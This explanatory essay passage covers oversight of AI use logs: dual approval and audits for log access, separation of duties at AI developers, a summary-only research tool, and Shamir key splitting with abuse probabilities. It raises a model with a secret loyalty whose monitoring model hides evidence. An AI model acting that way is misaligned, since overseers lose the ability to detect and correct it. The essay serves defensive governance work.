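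The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives a hypothetical example in which secrecy allows the administration to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that officials who can block a company's revenue could demand changes to what its models may output. Neither offers evidence that this has happened, but the public would be unlikely to find out if it did.

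The government's testers may not be a strong check either. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Testers who answer to the president's staff will find it harder to object to how those staff use a model.

Giving one body complete control would make these problems worse. Under a single national AI project, which some people in Washington want, no outsider would have AI good enough to check the project's models for secret loyalties, and a flaw in those models could affect the whole government at once. With several developers, an agency can use one company's model to check another's. Forethought accepts that a single project could improve security and reduce the pressure to race.

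Divided control is slower, and each body may assume that another is watching. Dividing control works better if each body has a different power. A government agency should be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, but it should follow published rules, and a court should review the decision soon afterwards. The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. The agency that can stop a model should not also choose who gets to use it early, because it could then reward friends as well as punish opponents.

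Governments also need to keep records of their own AI use. Forethought proposes that agencies log all their AI use and treat the logs as federal records, which they could not freely destroy. Software would report suspicious activity to congressional committees or to a court like the one that approves secret surveillance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more staff to examine AI in national security. Forethought acknowledges that these checks could slow adoption, but agencies should not use powerful models on their own country's citizens without recording that use.

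### Rules for opening the logs

Suppose an alert suggests that someone has stolen a customer's key, and an investigator at the developer wants to read the account's conversations. A sound procedure would begin with a written request that names the account, the dates and the reason. A second person would have to approve the request before the system opened any conversations.

If each of two people has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are is 0.25%, but only if the investigator cannot choose the second person. The system should therefore pick an approver at random from another department, since one who works for the investigator's manager adds very little protection. In an emergency, one person could open the records alone, but the system should alert a reviewer immediately and end access after an hour unless the reviewer extends it.

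The system should then record every search the investigator makes and every page they open. Searches are included because searching for a colleague's name can be an abuse even if the investigator never opens a result. The record should go to storage that the investigator's department cannot alter, and somebody has to read it. If an auditor checks a random 5% of readings, a person who snoops once has a 95% chance of escaping notice, while someone who snoops 50 times has an 8% chance. When people open only a few dozen conversations a week, as at Anthropic, the auditor can check every reading.

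The written reason should also limit what the investigator may search for and share. An investigator looking for a stolen key should not pass on a customer's merger plans or search the same records for employees who have complained. The software can enforce part of this by showing only records from the named account and dates and by ending access when the case closes. It cannot stop people from remembering what they read, so the company also needs penalties for misuse, and customers and employees need a way to complain.

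Rules on log access often define permitted purposes too vaguely. Almost anything can count as "security", including a search for employees who talked to METR. The rules should therefore list forbidden uses as well as permitted ones. They should forbid searches for contact with evaluators, regulators, lawyers and journalists unless a person outside management agrees that there is evidence of a serious breach, such as stolen model weights.

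### Separating readers from commanders

These rules fail if the people they restrict can change them. Forethought recommends adopting security measures that hold even against a developer's most senior executives, and giving different teams control of different stages of development. Likewise, those who direct powerful models should not control the logs of that work, and log reviewers should not be able to run the models unobserved.

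At a developer, this could work as follows:

- The chief executive can direct research but cannot turn off logging for any account, including their own.
- The monitoring team can read logs under the rules above but cannot change a model or grant itself access to one.
- A board committee approves any exception to logging, and an outside evaluator sees the list of exceptions.
- The evaluator reviews the executives' use and the monitoring team's use, because neither group should review itself.

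For especially risky work, Forethought would require several people to sign off before a model helped, and more people for projects that use a lot of computing power. Tracking computing power is also useful by itself. If a monthly report showed that three executives' private projects had used 15% of the company's computing power, directors would know to ask questions without reading any prompts.

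Forethought also suggests configuring models to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. This could work when no honest employee is left to notice the request. But models misclassify requests, so a novelist or a researcher studying coups could trigger a false alert. The alert should therefore start a request to open the record under the normal rules, instead of sending the whole conversation to an outsider.

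Since AI does much of the log reading, the monitoring model needs a check too. If a developer's models had a secret loyalty, its monitoring model might not report the evidence. An evaluator could run a sample of the logs through a competitor's model, on computers inside the developer so that the competitor never received the text.

### What researchers learned without reading conversations

Some questions about AI use can be answered without reading any individual's conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use a tool that provides only summaries to study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

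The researchers wrote questions such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answered them about every conversation. The tool, called Anthropic Insights, grouped similar answers, dropped groups that were too small, and gave the researchers a description and a count for each remaining group. No outside researcher saw an original conversation. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but it could not block a finding for being inconvenient.

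The Stanford group found that people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Outsiders could not have made these useful findings about society from public data, which include more casual use.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London tested the privacy protection by trying for two weeks to identify users from the results, and failed. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to require more users in each group.

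The same protection makes the tool unsuitable for catching a wrongdoer. Suppose one conversation in a million concerns a plot. A random sample of 250,000 would have about a 22% chance of including one, and if it did, the tool would drop that conversation or merge it into a larger group. The pilot also covered only people on consumer plans, leaving out business customers, API users and Anthropic's own internal use, where an executive's misuse would be.

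The researchers also could not check Claude's answers against the conversations. They first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading groups with Claude's users. Anthropic removed one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had distorted the answers. It also warns that the tool tends to exaggerate problems, for example by describing ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy", and advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is.

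Anthropic decided what to share. In each study, it altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, mainly descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a sensible reason, but a regulator checking those safeguards would need the original descriptions.

In its own search for break-ins, by contrast, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review and then worked out what had happened in particular cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. An overseer could combine the two methods by using summaries for routine questions and asking to open specific records only when something looks wrong.

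### Splitting the key among five holders

Someone still has to decide when to open those records. If the logs are encrypted, the developer can divide the key so that no single person can read them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The system picks a random curve that equals 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each person one point on it: (1, 12), (2, 23), (3, 40), (4, 63) and (5, 92). Three points determine a curve of this kind, so the first three holders can calculate the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Every possible key has a curve that passes through the same two points, so two holders learn nothing about the key. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

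The number of holders required should depend on how likely they are to be corrupt or unavailable. The following table assumes that each of the five has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unavailable, independently of the others.

| Holders needed | Chance that enough are corrupt to abuse the logs | Chance that enough are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
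| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

If three of the five holders are required, abuse needs at least three corrupt holders. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Including the chances of four and five raises the total to about 0.116%. If one holder is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Requiring all five almost eliminates abuse, but investigators would be locked out 41% of the time, perhaps during an attack. Three is a good compromise for most logs.

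The key holders should use threshold decryption, in which each holder's device does part of the calculation and the full key never exists in one place. If they put the key back together on one computer, somebody could copy it and read everything later. The system should also use a different key for each day and customer, so that someone approved to read one bank's records for Tuesday cannot read every customer's records for the year.

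The figures in the table hold only if the holders are independent. If three of them owe their jobs to the same person and would do what that person asked, a 5% chance that the person is corrupt makes the risk of abuse 5% as well, about 43 times the figure in the table. If only two holders share a loyalty, the risk is 0.73%, still six times the figure in the table. Availability also depends on independence. If three holders work in one office and a power cut makes them all unavailable, the remaining two cannot open the logs.

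Shared loyalties can be hard to see from job titles. Suppose a developer gives parts of the key to its head of security, a director, an outside evaluator, a government official and a representative of its customers. The chief executive may be able to dismiss the head of security, influence the director's reappointment and end the evaluator's contract, and so might control three of the five parts. Before anyone relies on the 0.12%, someone should find out who appoints each holder, who pays them and who could ruin their career. No one person should have any of these powers over more than two of the five holders, and preferably over no more than one.
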